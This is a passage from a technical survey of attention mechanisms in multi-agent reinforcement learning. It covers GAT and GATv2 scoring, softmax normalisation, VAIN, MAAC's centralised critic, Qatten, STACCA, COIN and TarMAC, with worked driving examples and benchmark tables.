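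Without the scaling, the score is h_i^T M h_j, with M = W_q^T W_k. This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is fixed. A network could learn M directly, but with the 512-number embeddings that Vaswani and colleagues used, M has 262,144 entries, while W_q and W_k together have 65,536 if queries and keys have length 64. Factoring M this way limits its rank to 64, so the score can depend on at most 64 learned features of each agent. Iqbal and Sha's critic computes several such scores in parallel, as the next section explains.

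Separate queries and keys remove the symmetry. Suppose each car's embedding is (p, 1), where p is its position along the road. The query (1, −p_i) and the key (p_j, 1) are both linear functions of these embeddings, and their inner product is p_j − p_i. If the rear car is at position 0 and the front car is at 2, the score is 2 when the rear car is the receiver and −2 when the front car is.

This score is highest for the car furthest ahead, but the driver needs the nearest one. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved more generally that if three keys lie on a line, no query can give the middle one the highest score, because the score changes steadily along the line and peaks at one end. A driver at 0 with other cars at −3, 1 and 5 therefore can't pick out the car at 1 with this score. The encoder can fix this by also computing p², which puts the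 keys on a curve. The query (−1, 2) and keys (p_j², p_j) then give scores of −15, 1 and −15, so the car at 1 wins. An encoder with a few layers can usually learn something similar, and Brody and colleagues expected the restriction to do little harm in practice, since a receiver only has to choose among its own neighbours.

### Additive scores and the ranking that never changes

Additive scoring feeds the two embeddings together into a small network that outputs the score. A well-known version comes from *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), or GAT, which scores only the neighbours of each node in a graph:

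s_ij = LeakyReLU( a·[W h_i ‖ W h_j] )

Here ‖ joins two vectors end to end, a and W are learned, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones by a constant factor.

The formula adds a separate term for each agent rather than comparing the two. An inner product with a joined vector splits into a part for each half, so the score is LeakyReLU(r_i + t_j), where r_i depends only on the receiver and t_j only on the sender. Because LeakyReLU is an increasing function, the senders rank in the same order for every receiver, with the largest t_j scoring highest. The receiver can change only how sharply the weights fall off along that order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

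For example, cars 1 and 2 may be about to meet at the north junction, and cars 3 and 4 at the south junction. Car 1 should give car 2 more weight than car 3, and car 4 should do the opposite. GAT cannot do this, because cars 1 and 4 both favour car 2 if t_2 is larger than t_3, and both favour car 3 if t_3 is larger. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) describes GAT's score as a bi-affine score without its bilinear term. A bi-affine score adds terms for each agent alone to the bilinear term h_i^T M h_j, the only part where the receiver and the sender interact.

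Brody and colleagues repaired the flaw by changing the order of operations. Their version, GATv2, uses the score

s_ij = a·LeakyReLU( W [h_i ‖ h_j] )

GAT applies its two learned linear maps one after the other, so they amount to a single linear map. GATv2 puts the nonlinearity between them, which makes the scoring function a network with one hidden layer. Suppose each car's embedding contains its junction number, n. One hidden unit can compute n_i − n_j and another n_j − n_i. After LeakyReLU, the two add up to a positive constant times |n_i − n_j|, and a negative final weight makes the score highest when the junctions match. Car 1 then favours car 2, and car 4 favours car 3. Brody and colleagues proved that a wide enough GATv2 layer can give each receiver any chosen preferred sender.

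GAT and GATv2 also performed differently on a lookup task. In each graph, some nodes had a letter and a number and others had only a letter, and the network had to give each letter-only node the number that went with its letter. GAT with one attention head could not fit the training data. With eight heads it could, but it generalised poorly to new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy with one head, even with 100 different letters.

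Brody and colleagues built the lookup task to expose the flaw, and the gains on ordinary data were smaller. On a benchmark of molecular properties, GATv2's average error was 11.5% lower than GAT's, and inner-product scoring's was 9.7% lower. On a standard node-classification benchmark, GAT and GATv2 differed by 0.3 percentage points. In link prediction, which means guessing which nodes are connected, a network that averaged each node's neighbours did better than both. Brody and colleagues advise asking whether the problem has one ranking of important nodes that holds for every node. If it does, GAT is enough.

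Agents in a team often don't share a single ranking of which other agents matter most, since the car that matters to one driver is rarely the one that matters to another. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) used a GATv2 layer in every policy they studied in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, and they point out that older graph networks in this field implicitly gave all agents equal influence.

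How much the exact formula matters probably varies with the task. *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017) compares four ways to score the relation between positions in a video, including inner products with and without a softmax and a score computed from the joined embeddings. The results on video classification hardly differed. This is weak evidence about teams, because video positions are not agents with goals, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a new scoring formula alone.

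### When to add and when to normalise

The choice between a plain sum and a softmax matters more in the junction example. The table below uses VAIN's kernel, with strength 1 for a car on car 1's crossing road and 0.135 for a car elsewhere. Cars send 1 if they are entering a junction and 0 if they are waiting. The softmax runs over the other cars only.

| Other cars | Car 1 receives, sum | Car 1 receives, softmax |
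|---|---|---|
| Crossing car enters, one elsewhere waits (scene A) | 1 | 0.881 |
| Crossing car waits, one elsewhere enters (scene B) | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| Two crossing cars, both enter | 2 | 1 |
| No crossing car, two elsewhere, one enters | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Crossing car enters, nine elsewhere wait | 1 | 0.451 |
| Crossing car waits, nine elsewhere enter | 1.218 | 0.549 |

With a sum, two crossing cars give 2. This is right for forces, because two collisions push a ball twice. Softmax weights always total 1, so car 1 gets the same answer from one entering car as from two, which is good enough for deciding whether to brake. Hoshen's rule is to use a sum for physical systems and a softmax for games, social behaviour and team play, where the effects do not simply add up. Wang and colleagues give a more practical reason to normalise, which is that the size of the input can vary. Without normalisation,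 the total tends to grow with the team, so the rest of the network may receive values that never occurred in training.

Softmax weights also always sum to 1. In the fourth row, no other car matters to car 1, but the two irrelevant cars share the whole weight, so car 1 receives 0.5, which it could easily mistake for a real warning. VAIN avoids most of this problem by including the agent itself in the softmax, at distance 0, and then setting the agent's own weight to zero. The weights on the others can therefore total much less than 1, and in the fourth row car 1 would receive 0.107 instead of 0.5.

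The last two rows show that nine irrelevant cars together outweigh the one that matters, whether or not we normalise. When the crossing car enters and the others wait, the sum still gives exactly 1, but the softmax reduces that car's message to 0.451. This is better than the 0.1 a plain average would give, but the softmax weight keeps falling as irrelevant cars arrive, reaching 0.069 with 99 of them.

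To hold the relevant weight at 0.881, the score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant agents. The gap must be 2 with one irrelevant car, 2 + ln 9 = 4.2 with nine, and 6.6 with 99. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most δ, every weight among n items lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights shrink like 1/n. They trained a network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the number of items. They also measured the score gaps in the language model Gemma 2B and found an average of 5.7. A gap that size lets one item hold half the weight against roughly 300 others, so the limit rarely matters for a team of ten if the network has learned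 to use such gaps. The risk comes from training a network on small teams, where a small gap is enough, and then running it on large ones.

One fix is to sharpen the softmax by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before exponentiating. At temperature zero, the highest score gets all the weight. Veličković and colleagues warn that sharpening can make a trained network less accurate, because the wrong item may have the highest score by a narrow margin. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, had more success with a network that compares items directly inside the layer. Trained with soft counting on sets of up to 16 items, it picked the right item only 42% of the time from 4,096. With the same weights at temperature zero, it was right at least 99.96% of the time at every size. This suggests that the network had learned the right comparisons and that soft counting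 blurred them. Mohsenvand's tasks were algorithms and logic puzzles, not teams of agents, and teams sometimes need averaging.

### What "linear" means

Only VAIN's encoder runs scale linearly with the number of agents, although Hoshen describes VAIN itself as scaling linearly. For 100 agents, VAIN runs its encoder 100 times, while the Interaction Network runs its relation network 9,900 times. VAIN still calculates a strength for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs, though each one takes little computation.

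For 100 agents, VAIN would need roughly a ninetieth of the multiplications that the relation network described above needs, if its encoder were the same size. One run of the relation network takes about 75,000 multiplications, leaving out its first layer, and outputs 50 numbers, so running it on all 9,900 pairs takes about 740 million. VAIN would run its encoder once per agent, which takes 7.5 million. Each pair would then need 10 multiplications for the distance and 50 to scale the message, or about 0.6 million for all the pairs. The pair operations would take more computation than the encoder runs only above about 1,250 agents. This estimate fits Hoshen's advice for teams of more than 1,000, which is to keep only each agent's nearest neighbours in the attention space, or to go back to CommNet if even that takes too much computation.

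The computation needed for additive and inner-product scores grows in the same way with the number of pairs. According to Vaswani and colleagues, inner products are much faster in practice because one highly optimised matrix multiplication can calculate all the scores at once.

### VAIN's tests in 2017

Hoshen compared VAIN with CommNet and the Interaction Network on three prediction tasks. In chess, the networks used each piece's type and square to predict which piece would move next in positions from about 10,000 online games. In soccer, they predicted the positions of tracked players over the next four seconds. In the third, they predicted the next step of 50 balls bouncing in a box.

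| | No interactions | CommNet | Interaction Network | VAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, share correct (higher is better) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.301 |
| Soccer, average error in metres | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Balls, root mean squared error | 0.547 | 0.510 | 0.139 | 0.135 |

The result is clearest for the balls. CommNet was hardly better than assuming constant velocity, while both designs that can single out particular balls cut the error by about three quarters. A ball's next bounce depends on the one or two balls it is about to hit, and averaging the messages of 49 balls dilutes theirs. VAIN used the unnormalised sum here because physical effects add up.

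VAIN's lead over the Interaction Network is much less certain. In chess, Hoshen gave the Interaction Network an encoder a quarter of the size of VAIN's, and it still needed around eight times as much computation. The comparison shows that VAIN was more accurate for the computation it used, but not that multiplying a strength by a message models chess better than a full pair network does. For the balls, the two were allowed equal computation, and VAIN's advantage was larger when that amount was small. Hoshen doesn't report the spread between training runs, so the gap between 0.139 and 0.135 could well be noise.

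The methods differ little in the soccer results. The one-centimetre difference is tiny, although VAIN needed only 4% as many encoder runs as the Interaction Network. For predictions half a second ahead, extending each player's current velocity was as accurate as VAIN. Information about the other players helped only over longer horizons, where CommNet's average did almost as well as the learned weights.

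All three tasks are supervised, so the networks trained on the correct answers, and no agent chose an action or earned a reward. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is noisier, and the attention weights have to improve through their effect on actions or on estimates of return. These tests show that learned strengths can capture which agents matter to which others, but not whether an agent trained on rewards would learn them.

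Hoshen explains the pattern by distinguishing sparse from mean-field attention. Attention is sparse when a few agents matter and the rest can be ignored, as with the balls. In one of Hoshen's figures, the ball on a collision course with the target gets much more weight than a closer ball that will miss it. Mean-field attention spreads weight widely because many agents matter a little and their effects add up. In soccer, a player's nearest teammates got the most weight, the other outfield players got roughly equal shares, and the goalkeeper usually got none. An average works in that case, and learned weights can only refine it.

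VAIN is less suitable when many agents matter and each has a strong, nonlinear effect. Hoshen's example is gravity among many bodies, which Interaction Networks handled well. Gravity could in principle be written as a strength times a message. If each body sent its mass and its mass times its position, and the strength were one over the distance cubed, a receiver could compute the exact pull on itself from the two weighted sums and its own position. But VAIN's kernel has a different shape, so it would have to approximate that strength, while a pair network can learn it directly.

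Some recent designs use both kinds of network. In *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for coordinating self-driving cars, one module learns a vector for each pair of vehicles by predicting how one will affect the other's next observation and reward. Graph attention then combines these vectors with information about all the vehicles. Both parts belong to the critic, so the cars do not have to run them on the road.

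## What does attention do in a critic that is used only during training?

Hoshen's networks learned their attention weights by supervised learning. Iqbal and Sha trained theirs on rewards and put the attention in the critic, in a method called Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic (MAAC). The agents act without the critic, so its attention weights affect their behaviour only through the return estimates that train the actors.

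### How MAAC estimates a return

For each agent, a single layer turns the agent's observation and action into an embedding:

e_i = g_i(o_i, a_i)

MAAC scores each pair of embeddings with a scaled query–key product, as in the last section, and a softmax over the other agents turns agent i's scores into weights α_ij. The summary of the other agents is then

x_i = Σ_{j≠i} α_ij h(V e_j)

where V is a learned matrix and h is a LeakyReLU. A two-layer network combines this summary with the agent's own embedding:

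Q_i(o, a) = f_i(e_i, x_i)

Here o and a are the observations and actions of all the agents. Iqbal and Sha run four copies of the attention step in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices W_q, W_k and V, and join the four summaries end to end. One head can give most of its weight to the car on the crossing road while another gives it to the car in front.

The agents have their own g_i and f_i but share the attention matrices, even if they are opponents. Iqbal and Sha justify this by treating the agents' returns as related regression problems, whose answers differ but depend on common features. All the critics therefore train together on one loss:

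L = Σ_i (Q_i(o, a) − y_i)², averaged over stored experience

y_i = r_i + γ [ Q̄_i(o′, a′) − η log π̄_i(a′_i | o′_i) ], averaged over the next actions a′

The bars mark copies of the networks that are updated slowly to keep the target stable. The logarithm term adds a small bonus for unpredictable actions, which keeps the agents exploring. This bonus comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), the single-agent algorithm that MAAC builds on. With eight agents, each stored step provides eight errors for training the shared matrices.

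### Judging one action while the others stay fixed

An agent's estimated return can be low because of its own action or because of what everyone else did. To separate the two, MAAC uses a counterfactual baseline, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced with a method called COMA. The baseline is the average of Q over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them, while the other agents' actions a_−i stay as they were. Subtracting it gives the advantage of the action taken:

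A_i(o, a) = Q_i(o, a) − Σ_{a′} π_i(a′ | o_i) Q_i(o, (a′, a_−i))

Suppose car 1 currently drives on with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. The penalty is 10 for a collision and 1 for braking. In scene A the crossing car is entering the junction, and in scene B only the irrelevant car is entering a junction.

| | Q, drive on | Q, brake | Baseline | Advantage, drive on | Advantage, brake |
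|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | −10 | −1 | −8.2 | −1.8 | +7.2 |
| Scene B | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The scene A baseline is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−1) = −8.2. Braking is much better than what car 1 usually does there, so training makes it more probable. If the cars share one reward and two other cars collide far away, the team's reward falls by another 10. Both Q-values in the row and the baseline also fall by 10, so car 1's advantages stay the same. If training used the temporal-difference error instead, that collision would count against whatever car 1 had just done.

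Subtracting the baseline does not bias the training. An actor's update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of log π, so the baseline b contributes, on average,

−b Σ_a π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b ∇ Σ_a π(a) = −b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the network's weights are. As Amato notes, the same holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. An older method, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have received had the agent taken some default action. That usually requires extra simulations and a sensible default, which can be hard to choose. COMA gets its comparison from the critic.

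MAAC computes the baseline with a single run of the critic instead of one run for every action agent i might take. It does this by removing a_i from agent i's own embedding and having f_i output one value per action. As a result, the same attention weights serve every candidate action. If car 1 can go straight or turn left, the crossing car may matter most for one choice and an oncoming car for the other, so x_i has to carry information about both, which having several attention heads probably makes easier.

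COMA's critic also outputs one value per action, but it takes a single concatenated input and assumes that the agents share a reward and a set of actions. When Foerster and colleagues replaced COMA's counterfactual baseline with a learned state-value function V in four small StarCraft battles, the average win rate fell from 87% to 83%, 81% to 71%, 82% to 76%, and 47% to 39%.

When actions are continuous, the baseline can't be computed by averaging over a list of possible actions. Iqbal and Sha suggest sampling actions or training a separate output for the baseline. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes MA-POCA, which trains a separate baseline network. For each agent, this network applies attention to the other agents' observations and actions and to the agent's own observation, but not its action. With N agents, leaving out each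 agent's action in turn gives up to N training samples from one step of experience.

MAAC also differs from MADDPG in sampling the other agents' actions from their current policies when it updates an actor. MADDPG takes these actions from stored experience, so an agent may learn to coordinate with behavior that its teammates' policies no longer produce.

### Information the actor never receives

MAAC's central assumption is that an agent needs the other agents' information to judge an action but not to choose one. This assumption fails in the three-car example. The critic gives braking an advantage of +7.2 in scene A and −0.8 in scene B, but car 1's actor can't tell the scenes apart, so it learns from the average. If the scenes are equally common, the average is +3.2, and car 1 learns to brake every time. If scene A came up only once in twenty times, driving on would return −0.5 on average,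 compared with −1 for braking, so car 1 would learn to drive on and would collide whenever the crossing car entered.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. A critic that takes only one agent's history converges to the centralised critic's values averaged over everything that agent can't observe. When the scenes are equally common, such a critic would value driving on at −5 and braking at −1, which gives a baseline of −4.2 and an advantage of +3.2 for braking, the same as the average above. Both critics give the actor the same update on average, but the centralised critic's updates vary more, in this case between +7.2 and −0.8. The proof assumes that both critics are accurate and take full histories, so it applies only loosely to MAAC, whose critic takes only current observations.

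The choice between a centralised and a decentralised critic matters in practice because critics are inaccurate, especially early in training. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off. A centralised critic's values are more stable when teammates change their behaviour, because it takes their actions as inputs, but the actors' updates are noisier. The paper does not expect either type of critic to always perform better. It also warns against critics that take only the environment's true state, which can bias the updates when agents observe only part of that state.

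In a critic, then, attention can only help by filtering many agents' inputs, which makes the estimates easier to learn.

### The 2019 experiments

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on three tasks in the multi-agent particle environments. In Cooperative Navigation, agents spread out over landmarks. In Treasure Collection, six hunters pick up treasure and take each piece to whichever of two "banks" matches its colour. Rover-Tower has four rovers, which cannot see their surroundings, and four towers, which can locate the rovers and their destinations. Each episode pairs every rover with a random tower. The tower can send its rover one of five signals, and the pair loses more reward the further the rover is from its destination.

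One comparison fixed all the attention weights at 1/(N−1), which makes x_i a plain average. Others used the critics of MADDPG and COMA, which concatenate their inputs. Iqbal and Sha retrained both with SAC so that the learning algorithm was the same, and gave all the methods about the same number of parameters.

| | Whose information affects an agent's return | Uniform weights | MADDPG + SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
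| Cooperative Navigation | The whole team's, about equally | −1.76, against −1.74 for MAAC | −2.09 |
| Treasure Collection | Mostly the whole team's | About as good as MAAC | Much worse |
| Rover-Tower, eight agents | One partner's, new each episode | Much worse than MAAC | Good |

The two navigation scores, −1.76 and −1.74, are effectively equal, since each has a standard error or standard deviation of 0.05. Iqbal and Sha explain that when agents share a reward, the critic does not need to single out particular agents. An agent's own observation also predicts much of its return in these tasks. In Treasure Collection, even DDPG, which trains each agent without information about the others, did surprisingly well.

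In Rover-Tower, the critic needs the destination that one particular tower observes. The *Deep Sets* theorem implies that a wide enough average could in principle carry every tower's information, labeled by tower. The failure of uniform weights therefore reflects what training found rather than a limit on what an average can represent. MAAC learned to give most of a rover's weight to the correct tower without any training signal for the pairing. A later section covers how far such weights can be trusted as explanations.

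Iqbal and Sha's best-known result is that MAAC's lead over MADDPG with SAC grew from 17% with four agents to 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. These figures come from Treasure Collection, where uniform weights also did well. They are good evidence for compressing the other agents into a fixed-length vector instead of concatenating their inputs, but they provide little evidence about selective weighting. Rover-Tower is more informative about this. MADDPG with SAC performed well there with eight agents but got worse with more pairs, while MAAC did not.

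Selective attention weights seem to help when an agent's return depends on a few other agents and which ones matter changes over time. This fits Hoshen's distinction between sparse and mean-field attention.

A fixed rule can sometimes replace attention in selecting which agents a critic considers. In *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) gave each MADDPG critic only the agent itself and its two nearest neighbours. On a version of Cooperative Navigation with three to nine agents, these critics did as well as or better than the full critic. The advantage was largest with five agents and shrank after that, and they expect the full critic to do better eventually as the number of agents grows, because the smaller critic loses information. The method also orders neighbours by distance, so a given input position always holds the nearest agent, which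 may explain part of the gain. In a task with an opponent, they found no significant difference in reward. They didn't compare their method with MAAC, and distance would be a poor guide in Rover-Tower, where a rover's partner can be any tower.

### Qatten: attention over the agents' own values

Attention can also help with value factorisation, which builds a team value, Q_tot, from the agents' own values Q_i. Value decomposition networks simply add these values. QMIX, a 2018 method, feeds them through a mixing network whose weights depend on the environment's state. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, use attention weights instead:

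Q_tot ≈ c(s) + Σ_h w_h(s) Σ_i λ_ih(s) Q_i

In Qatten, the query comes from the full state s, and agent i's key comes from its own features, such as its position and health. A softmax over the agents gives the weights λ_ih in each head h. The term c(s) is a learned number. The basic version sets every head weight w_h to 1. Qatten's scores measure how much each agent matters to the team, rather than to another agent as in MAAC.

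This formula is used only during training. None of the weights is negative, so raising one agent's Q_i never lowers Q_tot, and each agent can act by maximising its own Q_i. The weights determine how an error in Q_tot is divided among the agents during training. With one head, an agent with a weight of 0.5 gets a correction five times as strong as an agent with a weight of 0.1.

Yang and colleagues derive the weighted sum by considering what happens near the best joint action, assuming that actions are continuous. At the maximum, a tiny change in agent i's action leaves Q_tot unchanged to first order. If Q_tot depends on Q_i there, then Q_i must also be flat at that point:

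Q_i ≈ α_i + β_i (a_i − a_i*)²

Here a_i* is the agent's best action and α_i is the value of Q_i there. The true Q_tot may contain products such as Q_1 Q_2. Multiplying out two of these expressions gives one term with both squares in it, which is negligible near the maximum. The rest is linear in the agents' values:

Q_1 Q_2 ≈ α_2 Q_1 + α_1 Q_2 − α_1 α_2

For example, let α_1 = 3 and α_2 = 5. At Q_1 = 2.9 and Q_2 = 4.8, the product is 13.92 and the linear formula gives 13.9. Products of three or more values can be approximated in the same way, so Q_tot is approximately a weighted sum whose weights depend on the state.

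The derivation is a weaker justification than it looks. The approximation can be badly wrong far from the best joint action. For example, at Q_1 = Q_2 = 1, the product is 1 but the formula gives −7. Agents spend much of their training far from the best joint action, and the StarCraft actions in the experiments are discrete. The flatness step also requires Q_tot to depend on Q_i at the maximum, but the paper assumes only that Q_tot depends on Q_i somewhere. Yang and colleagues use one head for each order of product, but all the orders add up to a single coefficient per agent. The derivation doesn't ensure that these coefficients are positive, as softmax weights are.

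The experiments used SMAC, the original StarCraft benchmark. The table gives median win rates over five runs on some of the harder maps.

| Units per side | Qatten | QMIX | Plain sum | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 identical marines | 74 | 63 | 63 | 49 |
| 2 against 64 | 65 | 45 | 19 | 2 |
| 24 against 24 | 97 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| 10 against 12, mixed types | 79 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
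| 8 against 9, mixed types | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the 24-unit map, Yang and colleagues attribute Qatten's lead over QMIX to the four exploding units that decide the battle, since the weights can concentrate on them. But independent learners also won 97% of the battles, and the factorisation method QTRAN won all of them, so success there doesn't require attention weights. With five identical marines, the weights were nearly equal, as expected, yet Qatten still beat the plain sum by 11 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the weights, such as a higher weight on the last surviving marine. Qatten's advantage is clearest on the two maps with mixed unit types, where letting the head weights w_h vary with the state raised the win rate further.

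### Larger critics: STACCA and COIN

More recent critics add several stages of attention. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) introduces STACCA, designed for networks in which a local change can spread far, as an infection does. Its critic first uses graph attention to update each agent's embedding from its neighbours' embeddings. A transformer layer then applies attention between all pairs of agents, however far apart they are. Finally, a learned weighted average reduces all the embeddings to one vector, from which the critic estimates V(s), the expected return for the whole team.

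Graph attention alone would pass information along one link per layer, and the signal from a distant agent would become less distinct as it mixed with others. The transformer layer avoids this, but it requires computation that grows with the square of the number of agents, though only during training.

A critic that outputs only V(s) has no separate values for an agent's actions, so STACCA gets its counterfactual baseline from the simulator. For each agent and each action it could have taken, the simulator computes the next state that would have followed if everyone else had acted as they did. The critic then estimates the value of that state. The advantage is

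[r + γV(s′)] − Σ_{a′} π(a′) [r(a′) + γV(s′(a′))]

where r(a′) and s′(a′) are the reward and next state after the alternative action. With 50 agents and three actions each, this takes 150 branches per step. They are cheap here because an agent's action changes only its own setting, but the method needs a simulator that can branch, which COMA was designed to do without. Because the differences between branches can be tiny, STACCA also rescales the advantages across the agents at every step.

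Sinha and colleagues tested STACCA on containing an epidemic and spreading a rumour, both on a 50-agent network. A critic with graph attention did better than one with an ordinary neural network, and adding the transformer layer improved it further, especially on the rumour task. There, the chance of a rumour spreading depends on the share of all agents who already know it, which is a plain average. They didn't test a critic that received an average over all agents, so the results show that global information helps this critic, but not that it needs learned weights to get it. Replacing the counterfactual advantage with one signal shared by all the agents hurt performance on both tasks.

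STACCA's actor uses the same kind of layers but takes only an agent's immediate neighbourhood as input. Sinha and colleagues ran it, without retraining, on four networks of 1,000 agents. It eliminated the epidemic on three of the four, while an actor built from an ordinary neural network failed to do so on three.

COIN, the driving method from the last section, has two critics. One estimates a car's own return from its own observation and action. The other, which contains the pair vectors and the graph attention, estimates the return calculated from the average reward of all the cars. Because each pair vector depends on both cars, a sender's contribution can differ between receivers, which MAAC's message vectors don't allow.

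Zhang and colleagues compared COIN with six other methods in a driving simulator. At a junction without signals, 88.8% of COIN's cars reached their destinations and 3.9% collided. The next best method had a success rate of 75.2%. The table shows how removing parts of the critic changed COIN's success rate. It also includes independent TD3, which is close to the algorithm COIN builds on but has no centralised critic.

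| | Junction | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | 88.8 | 90.7 |
| Without graph attention | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| Without pair vectors | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| Without either | 67.6 | 80.1 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.7 | 81.1 |

Either component alone accounts for much of the gain, and with both removed COIN did slightly worse than independent TD3. Which component helps more depends on the scenario, so neither is clearly more important. MAAC was not among the six methods. The closest to it was TraCo, which applies attention to cars within 40 metres and reached 73.1% at the junction.

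COIN also trains a counterfactual baseline that leaves out the car's own action. The actor's loss subtracts this baseline from the team critic's value. As written, the subtraction has no effect on the actor's update, because the actor learns from how the critic's value changes with the car's own action, and the baseline doesn't depend on that action. Training the baseline might still help by improving layers it shares with the critic, but Zhang and colleagues did not test COIN without the baseline.

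### Putting attention in the actor as well

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) introduces TAAC, an extension of MAAC that uses attention in both the actor and the critic. The actor computes queries, keys and message vectors from every agent's observation, so the agents must share their observations while they act. This gives up decentralised execution, but could let car 1 tell the two scenes apart. TAAC keeps the counterfactual baseline and adds a "conformity loss", which penalises agents whose attention outputs are too similar, to encourage them to take different roles.

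Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora trained teams of three to play simulated soccer for seven days per algorithm, then had them play 5,000 games against one another. TAAC had the highest win rate, PPO came close behind and MAAC did much worse. But MAAC learned so slowly that they never moved it on to the later training stages, in which teams play against past versions of themselves, and they say a fairer comparison is needed. They also didn't test TAAC without the conformity loss, so the experiment can't separate the loss's effect from that of attention in the actor.

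The soccer task also gives the actor's attention little new information, because each player already observes the positions of all the other players and the ball, as well as the ball's velocity. That may be why PPO, whose players act on their own observations, came so close.

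## How do agents choose which messages to act on?

MAAC uses attention only during training, so car 1 still drives without knowing whether the crossing car is entering the junction. To use attention while acting, agents have to send each other the vectors that it combines. In TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication), each agent broadcasts a message vector and a key, and every receiver uses the keys to weight the messages. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019) trained the whole system on the task reward alone, without telling any agent whose messages to use.

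### How TarMAC weights messages

Each agent's policy is a GRU, a recurrent network whose hidden state h_i^t summarises what agent i has observed and received up to step t. The policy uses this state to output action probabilities and a message, which consists of a key k_i^t, called a signature by Das and colleagues, and a message vector v_i^t. The key usually had 16 numbers and the message vector 32.

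The other agents use the message one step later. Receiver j computes a query q_j^{t+1} from its own hidden state h_j^{t+1} and compares it with the keys of all N agents, including its own:

α_ji = softmax_i( q_j^{t+1} · k_i^t / √d )

c_j^{t+1} = Σ_i α_ji v_i^t

Here d is the length of the keys. The GRU then takes the summary c_j^{t+1} and the agent's next observation as input. Read literally, these formulas are circular, because the query used to compute c_j^{t+1} comes from a hidden state that itself depends on c_j^{t+1}. An implementation can avoid this by computing the query from the agent's hidden state before the messages arrived.

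Suppose each car's key and query both encode the junction it is nearing, and the scaled score is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise. Car 1's query matches its own key and car 2's but not car 3's, so the scores are 2, 2 and 0. Car 1 is not entering yet, so its own message is 0. After the softmax, car 1 receives 7.389/15.778 = 0.468 in scene A and 1/15.778 = 0.063 in scene B.

TarMAC, like VAIN, includes the agent itself in the softmax, so an agent can put weight on itself when no other agent matters, but a TarMAC agent also receives its own message. Das and colleagues found that this self-attention improved performance, especially when an agent had reached its goal and only needed to stay there.

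The agents can also exchange several rounds of messages before they act. After the first round, agent j combines the summary with its hidden state:

h′_j = tanh( W [c_j ‖ h_j] )

It then computes a new key, message vector and query from h′_j, and the agents repeat the exchange, so they can pass on what they have just received. For example, car 2 may learn in the first round that it has to wait because car 4 is in its way. In the second round, car 2 can tell car 1 that the junction will stay clear.

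### What the channel has to provide

In TarMAC, a sender gives each message a key that describes the kind of agent that needs it, such as cars travelling from west to east. Das and colleagues describe this as choosing whom to address, but the sender never names a recipient, and it has to produce the key before it knows the receivers' queries. This is easy in the traffic junction task, since a car's own road and position largely determine who needs to know about it. It is harder when a message matters because of something only the receiver knows. The sender then has to put enough general information in the key for the receiver's query to pick the message out.

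Every agent also needs a working channel to every other agent, because the softmax compares all N keys. With 20 cars and 48 numbers per message, each car receives 19 × 48 = 912 numbers per round, including messages it will give almost no weight. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists avoiding unnecessary exchanges as a benefit of targeted communication, but TarMAC does not avoid any, because its weights only change how much each message counts after it arrives. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds that scoring every pair takes extra computation during both training and execution, which makes large teams harder to run.

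TarMAC also does not protect a message when the channel can carry only part of it. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) addresses this separate problem by ordering the information within a message so that a receiver that gets only the beginning can still use it.

### The 2019 experiments

Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with agents that exchanged no messages and with agents that averaged the messages they received. In SHAPES, a grid of coloured shapes, four agents that each see a 5 × 5 patch have to find their targets. In House3D, a set of simulated homes, four agents with first-person vision have to find a fireplace. In the traffic junction task, cars have to get through the junction without colliding. The table gives success rates in per cent, with one round of messages.

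| | No messages | Average | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, targets differ | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| House3D, all seek the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Traffic junction, easy | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
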